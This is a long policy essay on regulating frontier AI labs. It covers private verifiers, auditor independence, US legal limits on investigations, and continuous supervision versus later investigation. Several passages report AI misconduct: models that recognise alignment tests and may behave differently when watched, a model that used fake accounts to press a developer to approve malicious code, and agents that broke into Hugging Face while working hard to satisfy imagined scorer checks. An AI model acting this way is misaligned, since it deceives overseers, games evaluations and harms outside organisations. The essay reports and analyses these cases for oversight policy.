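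In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An evaluator who ran such a test 1,000 times and discarded every run in which the model stated this suspicion would have about 40 left. If the model misbehaved in one of every 1,000 runs on average, there would be only about a 4% chance that those 40 included any misbehavior. Some of the 40 might also be misleading, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

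The 96% figure doesn't prove that the model's good behaviour was faked. A model that suspected a test just as often during real work would have no reason to behave differently there. The danger is a model that can tell tests from real work and behaves differently as a result. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well be better at this.

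Evaluators can try to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This method requires access to the model's internal workings, so an outsider who can only send questions cannot use it.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during one of the UK institute's tests, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagreed about whether they had improved or merely recognised the test. In a March review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) worried that models' awareness of being tested weakened the results of alignment tests.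 In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than it believes.

Knowing about a test can make a model more cautious, but it can also encourage cheating. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that a scorer would grade them, and they put enormous effort into satisfying checks they imagined it would make. Records of what agents do in ordinary work are better evidence than another staged test, which is a further reason to give assessors access to internal logs.

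### The FRONTIER Act and private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would replace some of this voluntary access with a legal duty. It relies on *independent verification organisations*, licensed private bodies that would check whether a lab's safety framework works. The bill had not become law by early December 2026. A variation on it, drafted by Anthropic, leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

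The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has promoted a similar idea since 2019, when she and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. In their design, the government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve those results. Each AI company must choose and pay one of these regulators. The government supervises the regulators and can withdraw their licences.

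This arrangement is meant to solve the problem of expertise. A private body can pay experts more than a government department can, and it can change its methods without waiting for a new rule. Competition should reward whoever finds cheaper or better ways to test a model. Freedman and Hadfield also point out that outsiders depended on the labs to learn of the summer's incidents, which is another reason to have verifiers with standing access to the logs.

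The weak point is that the government would struggle to judge the verifiers. It could judge restaurant inspectors by how many customers fell ill at the restaurants they approved, but AI catastrophes are likely to be so rare that a careless verifier and a careful one might have identical records for years. Officials would have to examine the verifiers' work directly, which requires much of the expertise the system was supposed to let them do without.

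### Auditors who depend on their clients

A verifier whom labs choose and pay may also try to please them. Enron's auditor had this problem. The best evidence that payment rules can fix it comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan took fresh measurements. The auditors had reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, but 59% did.

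The researchers then changed the rules for about half of the 473 factories in the experiment. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution.

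The Gujarat evidence strongly supports taking the choice of auditor away from the labs, as Anthropic's own proposal for random assignment would do. But the Gujarat auditors were measuring smoke, which anyone with the right equipment could measure again, whereas two competent teams can read the same transcripts and disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Repeat checks would therefore be better at catching an auditor who never read the transcripts than one who interpreted them generously.

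According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no money for its assessments, although it accepts model access and free computing credits from labs. The OpenAI investigation used about $400,000 in credits. Donations fund METR, and its policy is to disclose conflicts of interest that it cannot remove.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that the standards for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

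The last objection is the most serious, because greater independence would not resolve it. METR has published criticisms of the labs despite its ties to them. But a reviewer that needs a lab's permission cannot make the lab fix anything, and a lab that disliked its findings could invite another reviewer.

Some alternatives have conflicts of interest too. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. It names the consultancy Accenture as one of its evaluators. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to sell Claude-based services, and about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained for it. Even if Anthropic pays little for the evaluation, a damaging report could hurt Accenture's own business.

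### What governments can afford

| Public body | Size or budget | Power to test a model |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, its first full year | Only by agreement |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Only by agreement |
| AI Office (EU) | 140 staff in 2026, of whom 40 worked on AI safety | Compulsory |

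The computing credits for METR's six days at OpenAI would have used 4% of CAISSI's 2024 allocation. The body with the strongest legal powers has fewer safety staff than the British institute, which has none of those powers.

Pay is a harder problem than headcount. Most US civil servants cannot earn more than about $197,000 a year. The UK institute, which pays above normal civil-service rates, has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, or about $190,000. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI gave its employees shares worth an average of about $1.5 million each in 2025, more than seven times the US limit, on top of their salaries.

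Governments can still attract good people, because some researchers value the work or want influence over policy. The British institute recruited staff from leading labs and has found problems that the labs then had to explain. Keeping these people is harder once they have families, mortgages and an offer from a lab. A supervisor could reduce its costs by hiring a small permanent team to set the questions and check the answers, and by making labs pay for outside experts, as British regulators do with banks.

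### Regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 policy experts about this danger in AI for a 2024 paper. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others.

Fifteen of the 17 experts mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten mentioned the influence of industry money on academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. These are opinions about how capture could happen, and they don't measure how often it has. But there are examples of these channels from 2026, such as Anthropic's draft bill and the labs' right to redact outside reviews.

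The movement of staff between regulators and companies is another risk, though evidence from other fields is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending companies had, on average, been tougher enforcers, perhaps because tough cases showed their skill. A tester who hopes to work for a lab might also gain more by finding a serious flaw than by overlooking one. The incentive is worse for a manager who decides whether to publish the flaw.

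A strict ban on such moves would be difficult in a field this small. Paul Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI, founded the research group from which METR grew, led safety work at the American institute that became CAISI, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Few people have comparable experience, and excluding everyone with ties to a lab would rule out many of those who can interpret the evidence. The experts consulted by Wei and colleagues favoured building more expertise inside government and funding research with money from outside the companies. Officials could also stay out of decisions about former employers and wait a year or two before joining a lab they had assessed, though governments would probably have to pay them more in return.

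## What legal limits and risks of abuse do these powers carry?

Officials hostile to a company can use an investigation to punish it. American law deals with this danger mainly by letting the company go to court. Judges rarely block a demand for documents, but they look more closely at surprise inspections, requirements to publish opinions, and demands that seem retaliatory.

### Why courts usually enforce demands

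In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers refused to give the Labor Department records it wanted to check for compliance with wage laws. They argued that the department first had to show that those laws covered them, but the Supreme Court disagreed. The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, but the Court reasoned that a demand for a company's records is not a search of its building, so officials need no evidence of an offence. Four years later, in *Morton Salt*, the Court turned this reasoning into the test that courts still use, which asks whether the agency has the authority to investigate, the demand is clear enough and the material is relevant.

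Each part of the test favours the agency. The agency defines the subject of the investigation, so it has a large say in what is relevant. Courts usually won't consider whether the company broke the law until the agency brings a case. It is also hard for a company to object that a demand is too burdensome. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, held that the demand must threaten to seriously disrupt the company's normal operations. OpenAI might meet that standard if the FTC asked for all the billions of agent runs that OpenAI reviewed after the Medicare breach, but it could hardly do so if the FTC asked only for the 1,196 transcripts OpenAI has already given to outside investigators.

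A company can also withhold confidential legal advice, so labs might have lawyers commission every incident report, though this does not always keep the reports private. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. A federal court still ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway.

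American corporations cannot withhold documents on the ground that they would be incriminating, although executives can refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them personally. European law gives companies a little more protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the European Commission may demand facts and documents but may not make a company admit an infringement. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, the AI Office could ask a lab when it learned of an incident, but not whether it had broken its duty to report "without undue delay".

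### When inspectors need a judge

Inspectors who want to enter a building face a stricter rule. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an Idaho plumbing and electrical contractor turned away a workplace-safety inspector, and the Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant. The warrant is easy to get because the inspector does not need evidence of a violation and can instead show that a neutral plan, such as visiting firms in rotation, led to that business. Requiring one or the other makes it harder to single out a company for political reasons.

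Officials may inspect some closely regulated industries without a warrant. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, and struck down a city rule that let police read guest registers on demand because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty for refusing.

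AI labs may be more dangerous than hotels, but they have almost no history of close regulation, so Congress could not safely assume that courts would add them to the four industries that officials can inspect without a warrant. A law could instead let officials get a warrant without telling the lab, which would preserve the surprise needed for an emergency drill or a check on a test network.

### Facts, opinions and compelled speech

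A duty to publish can also conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, allows the government to require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the duty serves a public interest and is not too burdensome. Courts usually apply a much stricter test to other compelled speech, and the government often fails it.

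*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows a legal limit on transparency laws. California required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they defined and handled content such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the reports would make companies express opinions on contested political questions. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce that part of the law, but companies still have to post their terms of service.

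A lab could make a similar argument against SB 53. The number of test runs in which an agent broke its limits is a fact, but the claim that a model poses an acceptable risk of catastrophe is an opinion. That opinion is controversial, since the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, thinks AI companies exaggerate the danger. A lab that agreed with him could object to assessing its models against California's definition of catastrophic risk.

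*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) gives some reason to expect this argument to fail. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess the risk of children seeing harmful content, even though the assessments went to the state and not to the public. But the court also remarked that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable, because its objection was to making companies judge speech. Most of a lab's assessments concern cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The hardest case would be a test of whether a chatbot explains how to make a pathogen, because the explanation is text.

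Legislators can lower the legal risk by asking for test methods, results and incident dates, and letting each lab state its conclusions in its own words. SB 53 partly does this by letting labs set their own capability thresholds.

### Trade secrets and hackers

Pesticide makers must give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data before they can sell a product. In 1972 Congress promised to protect trade secrets in this data. In 1978 it changed the law to let the agency publish much of the data and use it when judging competitors' products. Monsanto sued. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it promised to keep secret. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the 1978 change, because it knew the new terms and accepted them in exchange for permission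 to sell.

An AI law should therefore specify what information officials may publish before they begin to collect any. Even that may not be enough if the company gets nothing in return. A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish the lists. A federal appeals court struck it down in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). According to the lead opinion, permission to keep selling cigarettes was not a special benefit that justified taking the recipes. Labs could make the same argument against a law that let officials publish their training methods. Publishing safety test results is easier to defend, since they usually reveal less to competitors.

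Theft is a bigger worry than publication. In 2025 the OCC, one of the main American bank supervisors, disclosed that hackers had been reading its officials' emails for more than a year. Some of the emails contained details of banks' finances. In response, JPMorgan Chase and BNY sent the agency less information electronically. The episode supports Wills's warning about gathering several labs' secrets in one office.

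Federal employees who leak trade secrets can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year, but those penalties don't stop foreign hackers from stealing them. Collecting less information is a better protection, and officials rarely need their own copy of a model's weights because they can test the model on the lab's computers.

### The FTC and Media Matters

In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters, a left-leaning nonprofit media watchdog, a civil investigative demand, the same tool it later used on OpenAI and Anthropic. Media Matters had reported in 2023 that major brands' advertisements were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts on Elon Musk's social network, X. Several companies then paused their advertising there. The FTC was investigating whether Media Matters had illegally colluded with advertisers. It demanded all the group's studies of social media advertising, the data and code behind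 them, and its regular budgets and financial statements, according to the D.C. Circuit (2025).

Media Matters sued in June. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025) reports that Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand on 15 August, calling the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation", and that two of three appeals judges refused to suspend the order in October. They observed that the FTC had not told Media Matters which law it might have broken or what conduct was under investigation. But they left the agency free to prove later that it would have sent the demand anyway, for legitimate reasons.

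*DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe* (Dreid, 2026) reports that the appeals judges questioned the FTC's lawyer harshly on 13 April 2026. Three days later the FTC withdrew its demand to Media Matters, saying that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. Media Matters dropped its lawsuit in May, after the FTC agreed never to send it a substantially similar demand. The appeals court therefore made no final ruling on whether the FTC had retaliated.

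Media Matters won, but only after almost a year in court. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, faced a similar FTC demand. It handed over more than 41,000 pages and asked the agency to cancel the rest of the demand. The FTC refused, but withdrew the demand after NewsGuard had sued, on the same day that it withdrew its demand to Media Matters. A frontier lab can afford this kind of lawsuit, but METR, which the FTC is also investigating, has much less money for lawyers.

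A company faces no penalty until a court enforces the FTC's demand, so the agency argued that Media Matters had sued too early. In spring 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for First Choice, an anti-abortion pregnancy centre fighting a subpoena from New Jersey. Dreid's *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (2026) reports Media Matters' argument that the decision supported a court's power to step in before enforcement. A lab that suspected retaliation would probably also sue before enforcement.

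To win, the lab would have to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government had done something serious enough to deter a speaker, and that the government had acted because of the speech. The third point would be difficult to prove on current evidence. The labs have admitted to break-ins, which gives the FTC an obvious reason to ask questions, and the investigation covers OpenAI and others as well as the more outspoken Anthropic. But there are some grounds for suspicion. Ferguson had criticised the labs' warnings, and Curi pointed out that the demands for Anthropic executives' testimony went out on the day the company pitched its share offering. The investigation also began before the labs' admissions, and the FTC has not published its original reason.

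### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Two court decisions in the government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic differ on officials' motives. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the facts, most of which are undisputed.

From autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's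 technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked these measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation. The Pentagon had praised Claude for two years while the same restrictions were in force, and it kept negotiating after the ban, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. Its written justification was a four-page memo from Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose reasons for distrusting Anthropic included the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

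The Pentagon had also excluded Claude from its supply chain under a separate statute that allows review only in the D.C. Circuit. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of that court's three judges upheld the exclusion on 25 September. They agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion. As quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), they noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Officials acted only after Anthropic rejected a contract term. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not decide the speech question.

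On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

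The government cut off a supplier here, rather than investigating it or demanding its records. But if a lab accused the FTC of investigating it out of revenge, a court would have to consider the same question about motive, and judges reached opposite answers on largely the same events. A lab therefore cannot be confident that the courts would protect it.

The dispute also gives labs a reason to be less candid. The D.C. Circuit's majority treated Anthropic's own description of the limits it builds into Claude as evidence of a security risk. Anthropic would also send any warnings about breaches through the system Michael is designing, while suing his department.

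### Commissioners the President can dismiss

Congress used to protect regulators from political pressure by limiting the President's power to remove them. The FTC's statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without alleging any of these grounds. Her dismissal letter described her continued service as "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026).

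In late June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overturned *Humphrey's Executor*. On the same day it declined to let him remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, according to the National Constitution Center. In an earlier order, the Court had called the Fed a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" with roots in the country's first national banks, a description that would not fit a new AI commission.

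Congress could still create an AI commission with fixed terms and members from both parties, but a President could probably dismiss any member who refused to investigate a critic or insisted on investigating a friend. The danger of protecting friends is easier to overlook because a company can sue over a hostile investigation, but usually nobody can sue over one that officials quietly drop.

Supporters of the ruling reply that voters can hold a President responsible for what agencies do, whereas nobody elects a commissioner. That is a fair argument about general policy, but it is weaker for decisions about which company to investigate, because voters rarely hear about them.

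The ruling does not apply to state regulators or private verifiers, so an AI law could divide its powers among several bodies that no single politician controls. Europe has a mixed model, in which the AI Office is part of the European Commission, a political body, while EU law requires national data-protection regulators to be independent.

### Fines and juries

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use in-house judges to impose penalties for fraud. In *FCC v. AT&T*, decided on 4 June 2026, the Court considered whether the Federal Communications Commission's fines had the same problem. The FCC had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data.

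The FCC won by eight votes to one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) and other accounts of the ruling, the agency's orders do not finally settle what a company owes. A company can refuse to pay, wait for the government to sue, and then have a jury consider the case from the start. Mayer Brown (2026) reads the decision as allowing an agency to find a violation and set a penalty without a jury if the duty to pay begins only after a jury trial. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that AT&T and Verizon had paid because they believed the orders were binding.

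Congress could therefore let an AI regulator announce a fine on its own, but the regulator could not count on collecting it quickly. A lab with good lawyers could make the regulator prove its whole case again in court. Some labs might pay to avoid the publicity of a trial, particularly if the evidence included embarrassing internal messages. Neither this decision nor *Slaughter* weakens an agency's power to demand documents.

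### Safeguards that could prevent abuse

Existing regimes protect companies in quite different ways.

| Regime | Must officials give reasons? | Can a court step in? | Is the material confidential? | Do different bodies collect information and punish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC demands | Yes, to the company | Yes, before any penalty for refusing | Mostly | No |
| EU AI Office requests | Yes, to the company | Yes, when it reviews a fine | Mostly | No |
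| US bank supervision | No | Yes for formal orders, rarely for ordinary findings | Yes | No |
| California's AI incident reports | The law sets the triggers | Yes, because the state must sue for a penalty | Yes | Partly |
| NASA's aviation reports | Not needed, because reports are voluntary | Not needed | Yes, and NASA removes names | Yes |

Bank supervision has the weakest protection against a hostile official. Because its findings are secret, a supervisor can pressure a bank without the public knowing. In the 2010s payday lenders complained that FDIC officials were privately urging banks to drop them as customers, although their business was legal. In 2019 the FDIC settled a lawsuit and acknowledged that some employees had acted inconsistently with its policies. A supervisor of AI labs could similarly hint that a company should drop a lawsuit or change how its chatbot answers political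 questions.

Giving reasons helps only if someone can check them. The FTC's rules required it to tell Media Matters what it was investigating, but a court pointed out that it had not. Publishing every demand immediately would be unfair to companies that turn out to have done nothing wrong, and could move share prices. A regulator could instead publish its criteria for choosing companies and report each year how many demands it had sent to each lab. It could also put routine questions to every frontier lab at the same time, which would make it harder to single one out. A demand to a single lab would then need a specific written reason that a judge could examine.

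Labs would report incidents more candidly if the people who collect the reports were separate from those who punish violations. California only partly separates these roles, because the office that receives incident reports can pass them on. A stricter law could bar prosecutors from using a lab's own report against it but still let them demand the underlying logs. However, prosecutors might then start investigating late or miss a serious violation.

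## Should regulators supervise AI labs continuously, or investigate only after something goes wrong?

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that officials may investigate a lab after a serious incident. They disagree about how much officials should see before one happens and whether a new law for labs is necessary.

### The case for constant supervision

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills treats supervision as a last resort because it gives officials so much discretion. Wills would allow it only if no other form of regulation could achieve the aim, the aim mattered more than the risks of that discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

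On the first, Wills argues that fixed rules soon go out of date in a field that changes this fast. Many of the gravest risks are still speculative, so legislators don't yet know which rules to write. Supervisors could watch the labs before rules are written, and would learn about new abilities a lab had not announced and how its staff were using unreleased models. A company now decides alone whether to release a risky model, whereas supervision would put "the public interest in-the-loop".

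The second condition depends on how bad the harm could be, and lawsuits are a poor remedy for something like a weapons attack. The third condition is the hardest to meet. Extra supervision made banks less risky, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew of serious weaknesses and didn't act in time.

Michael Bennett adds in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* that the right frequency of checks depends on how quickly safety can deteriorate. Labs now concentrate their safety tests around the release of a new model. Bennett expects the most serious risks to arise earlier, when a lab uses its best models to build the next ones, and a yearly inspection could easily miss them. Predictable reports are also easier to game than questions that can come at any time.

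Supervision on this scale is expensive, so Bennett thinks it makes sense only when accidents are very harmful and there are few companies to watch. The United States has 54 nuclear plants but only a handful of frontier labs. Giving each of three to six labs a team of 15 to 20 people, like the teams at the largest banks, would take 45 to 120 people.

### Reducing uncertainty first

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover companies, mainly because many dangers do not come from any single model. A lab might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. In their example, the law would apply to anyone spending more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. They leave open how much it should demand of these companies.

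Some compare AI labs to banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drugmaker's actions rarely make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory.

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a lab could have to report at regular intervals any major new ability or dangerous tendency it had found in its models, including those still in training. It would also report big decisions made between these regular reports. They warn against making the law apply only once a model shows dangerous properties, because labs would then have a reason not to look for them.

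The Institute for Law & AI wants officials to be able to follow up on such reports. In August 2026 its head of US policy, Mackenzie Arnold, said that "voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient". Arnold called for compulsory incident reporting, power to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into how labs use models internally.

LawAI's Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock give a broader reason in an essay on what they call "radical optionality". They think governments should avoid heavy rules for now but quickly build the expertise, channels of information and legal powers they might need later. Building these takes years, so a government that waited for proof of danger would start too late. Wills would agree with most of this but, unlike them, would let officials question a lab when nothing had been reported.

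### The case for relying on existing law

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI investor, argued in 2024 that safety depends on how a technology is applied. He compared AI to an electric motor, which could power a blender, a medical device or a bomb, so examining the motor alone can't show whether the product is safe. On this view, governments should punish fraud, hacking and unsafe medical products whether or not someone used AI, and should not regulate the underlying technology.

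Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can check the sender and the links. They would therefore spend more on defences like these filters. They also worry that restricting who can build powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies, but they want governments to monitor how AI is used and how it fails.

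The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for this position because it happened while OpenAI was running its own test, and no customer was misusing a product. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that users cannot detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training, and that rules on use can burden far more people than rules on labs. Under a Texas bill considered in 2025, a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment for the site's algorithm.

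The labs themselves could be liable for harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in 2024 that developers know more about their models than any regulator does, so the law should make them pay for the risks they create and let them decide how to reduce those risks. But no company could pay for the worst disasters, so Weil proposed adding punitive damages in smaller cases that came from the same kind of risk.

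Suppose a lab's testing practice has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the lab could pay only $100 billion. The expected damage beyond what the lab could pay is $90 million a year (0.0001 × $900 billion). If the practice also led to three lawsuits a year over minor break-ins, each would need to include $30 million in punitive damages to cover that amount.

The arithmetic is correct, but nobody knows the chance of disaster, and American courts normally reserve punitive damages for conduct much worse than carelessness. Victims also have to know whom to sue, and most of the summer's victims did not notice anything.

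### The case that new rules protect large companies

In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen made a well-known version of this argument, comparing AI regulation to Prohibition, which sincere reformers supported and bootleggers profited from. In his account, the bootleggers are AI executives who want the government to shield them from start-ups and free models. Andreessen has an interest too, because his firm invests in start-ups, but his argument could still be right.

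OpenAI met the same suspicion when it asked California for stricter rules in August 2026. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI software company AI Squared, said the extra staff, technology and review committees would slow development and could form a "moat" around established companies. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary.

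OpenAI's experience suggests that safeguards can slow useful research. The company said its stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It adopted these measures voluntarily after its agents broke into another company, so the delays do not show that the measures were wasteful.

### What the labs ask for

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, while OpenAI lobbied against it. By June 2026 both companies wanted a federal law. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a stronger CAISI and national rules based on the three state laws. OpenAI's chief executive still urged Congress to reject compulsory approvals before release, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

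A week later Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. He said Anthropic had favoured transparency alone in 2023 and 2024 because laws written too early might impose pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage a frontier model could do to cybersecurity, so Anthropic's biggest change of position came before the summer's break-ins.

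OpenAI then went further, asking California on 21 August to make labs monitor models during training and testing. On 9 September it called for compulsory national rules in Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Shah linked the announcement to the rogue agents in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI also endorsed four Californian bills, including some it had previously declined to support. One of them, now law, creates a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations from January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

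Six days later OpenAI backed the audits in the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that this was the company's first support for a federal bill that would require outside audits. On the same day, *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman had promised to slow AI development without waiting for Congress.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
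|---|---|---|
| Who should the rules cover? | The few well-funded labs with the most capable models | Developers above 10^25 operations with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending |
| Could officials block a release? | No, under its June plan | Yes, with limits on their discretion |
| Which incidents must labs disclose? | Break-ins that materially affect another organisation, to that organisation; wider federal reports still undecided | Critical safety incidents, to the government within 15 days |
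| Should federal law replace state laws? | Yes, on frontier safety | Only if it is at least as strict as Anthropic's strongest proposals |

OpenAI's rule on break-ins would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's proposal, published a month before the attack, defines reportable incidents much as the states do, so it might not have covered the attack. Neither company asks for government supervisors with standing access to its records and staff. Anthropic comes closer, since it says a government agency would ideally be able to do the outside evaluator's job.

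Companies' preferences influence which bills pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

### The Hugging Face break-in under five regimes

The table compares what happened under self-regulation and later investigation with what three other regimes could have revealed if they had been in force since May 2026.

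| Regime | Who would have learned of the break-in, and when | Who would have learned of the May warnings, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI by 20 July; the public learned of OpenAI's role on 21 July | The public, on 26 August, because OpenAI published them |
| State reporting law | A state office, if the event counted: by 23 July under New York's deadline or 4 August under California's | Probably nobody, because a report can be very short |
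| Investigation after the event | Officials, from the July announcements; California's subpoena followed at the end of September and the FTC's demands on 14 October | Investigators, once OpenAI handed over its internal messages |
| Private verification | A licensed verifier, by about 20 July | The verifier, between late May and early July, if it examined the right records |
| Continuous supervision | Officials assigned to OpenAI, by about 20 July | The same officials, between late May and early July, if staff told them or they examined the right records |

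A state report would have arrived after OpenAI's public announcement, so officials would have learned little from it. It would be more useful with a lab that wanted to keep quiet. The first known subpoena came about ten weeks after the announcement, but investigators can use testimony to find out why managers missed the warnings.

Only a verifier or supervisor would have had a chance of preventing the attack, and their powers would have differed. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could see a very large lab's unredacted records at any time. It would have to alert the government only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, and then within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill defines a catastrophe much as the state laws do, and agents with unauthorised internet access would hardly have seemed that dangerous in May. A supervisor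 with the powers Wills describes could have made OpenAI close the connection.

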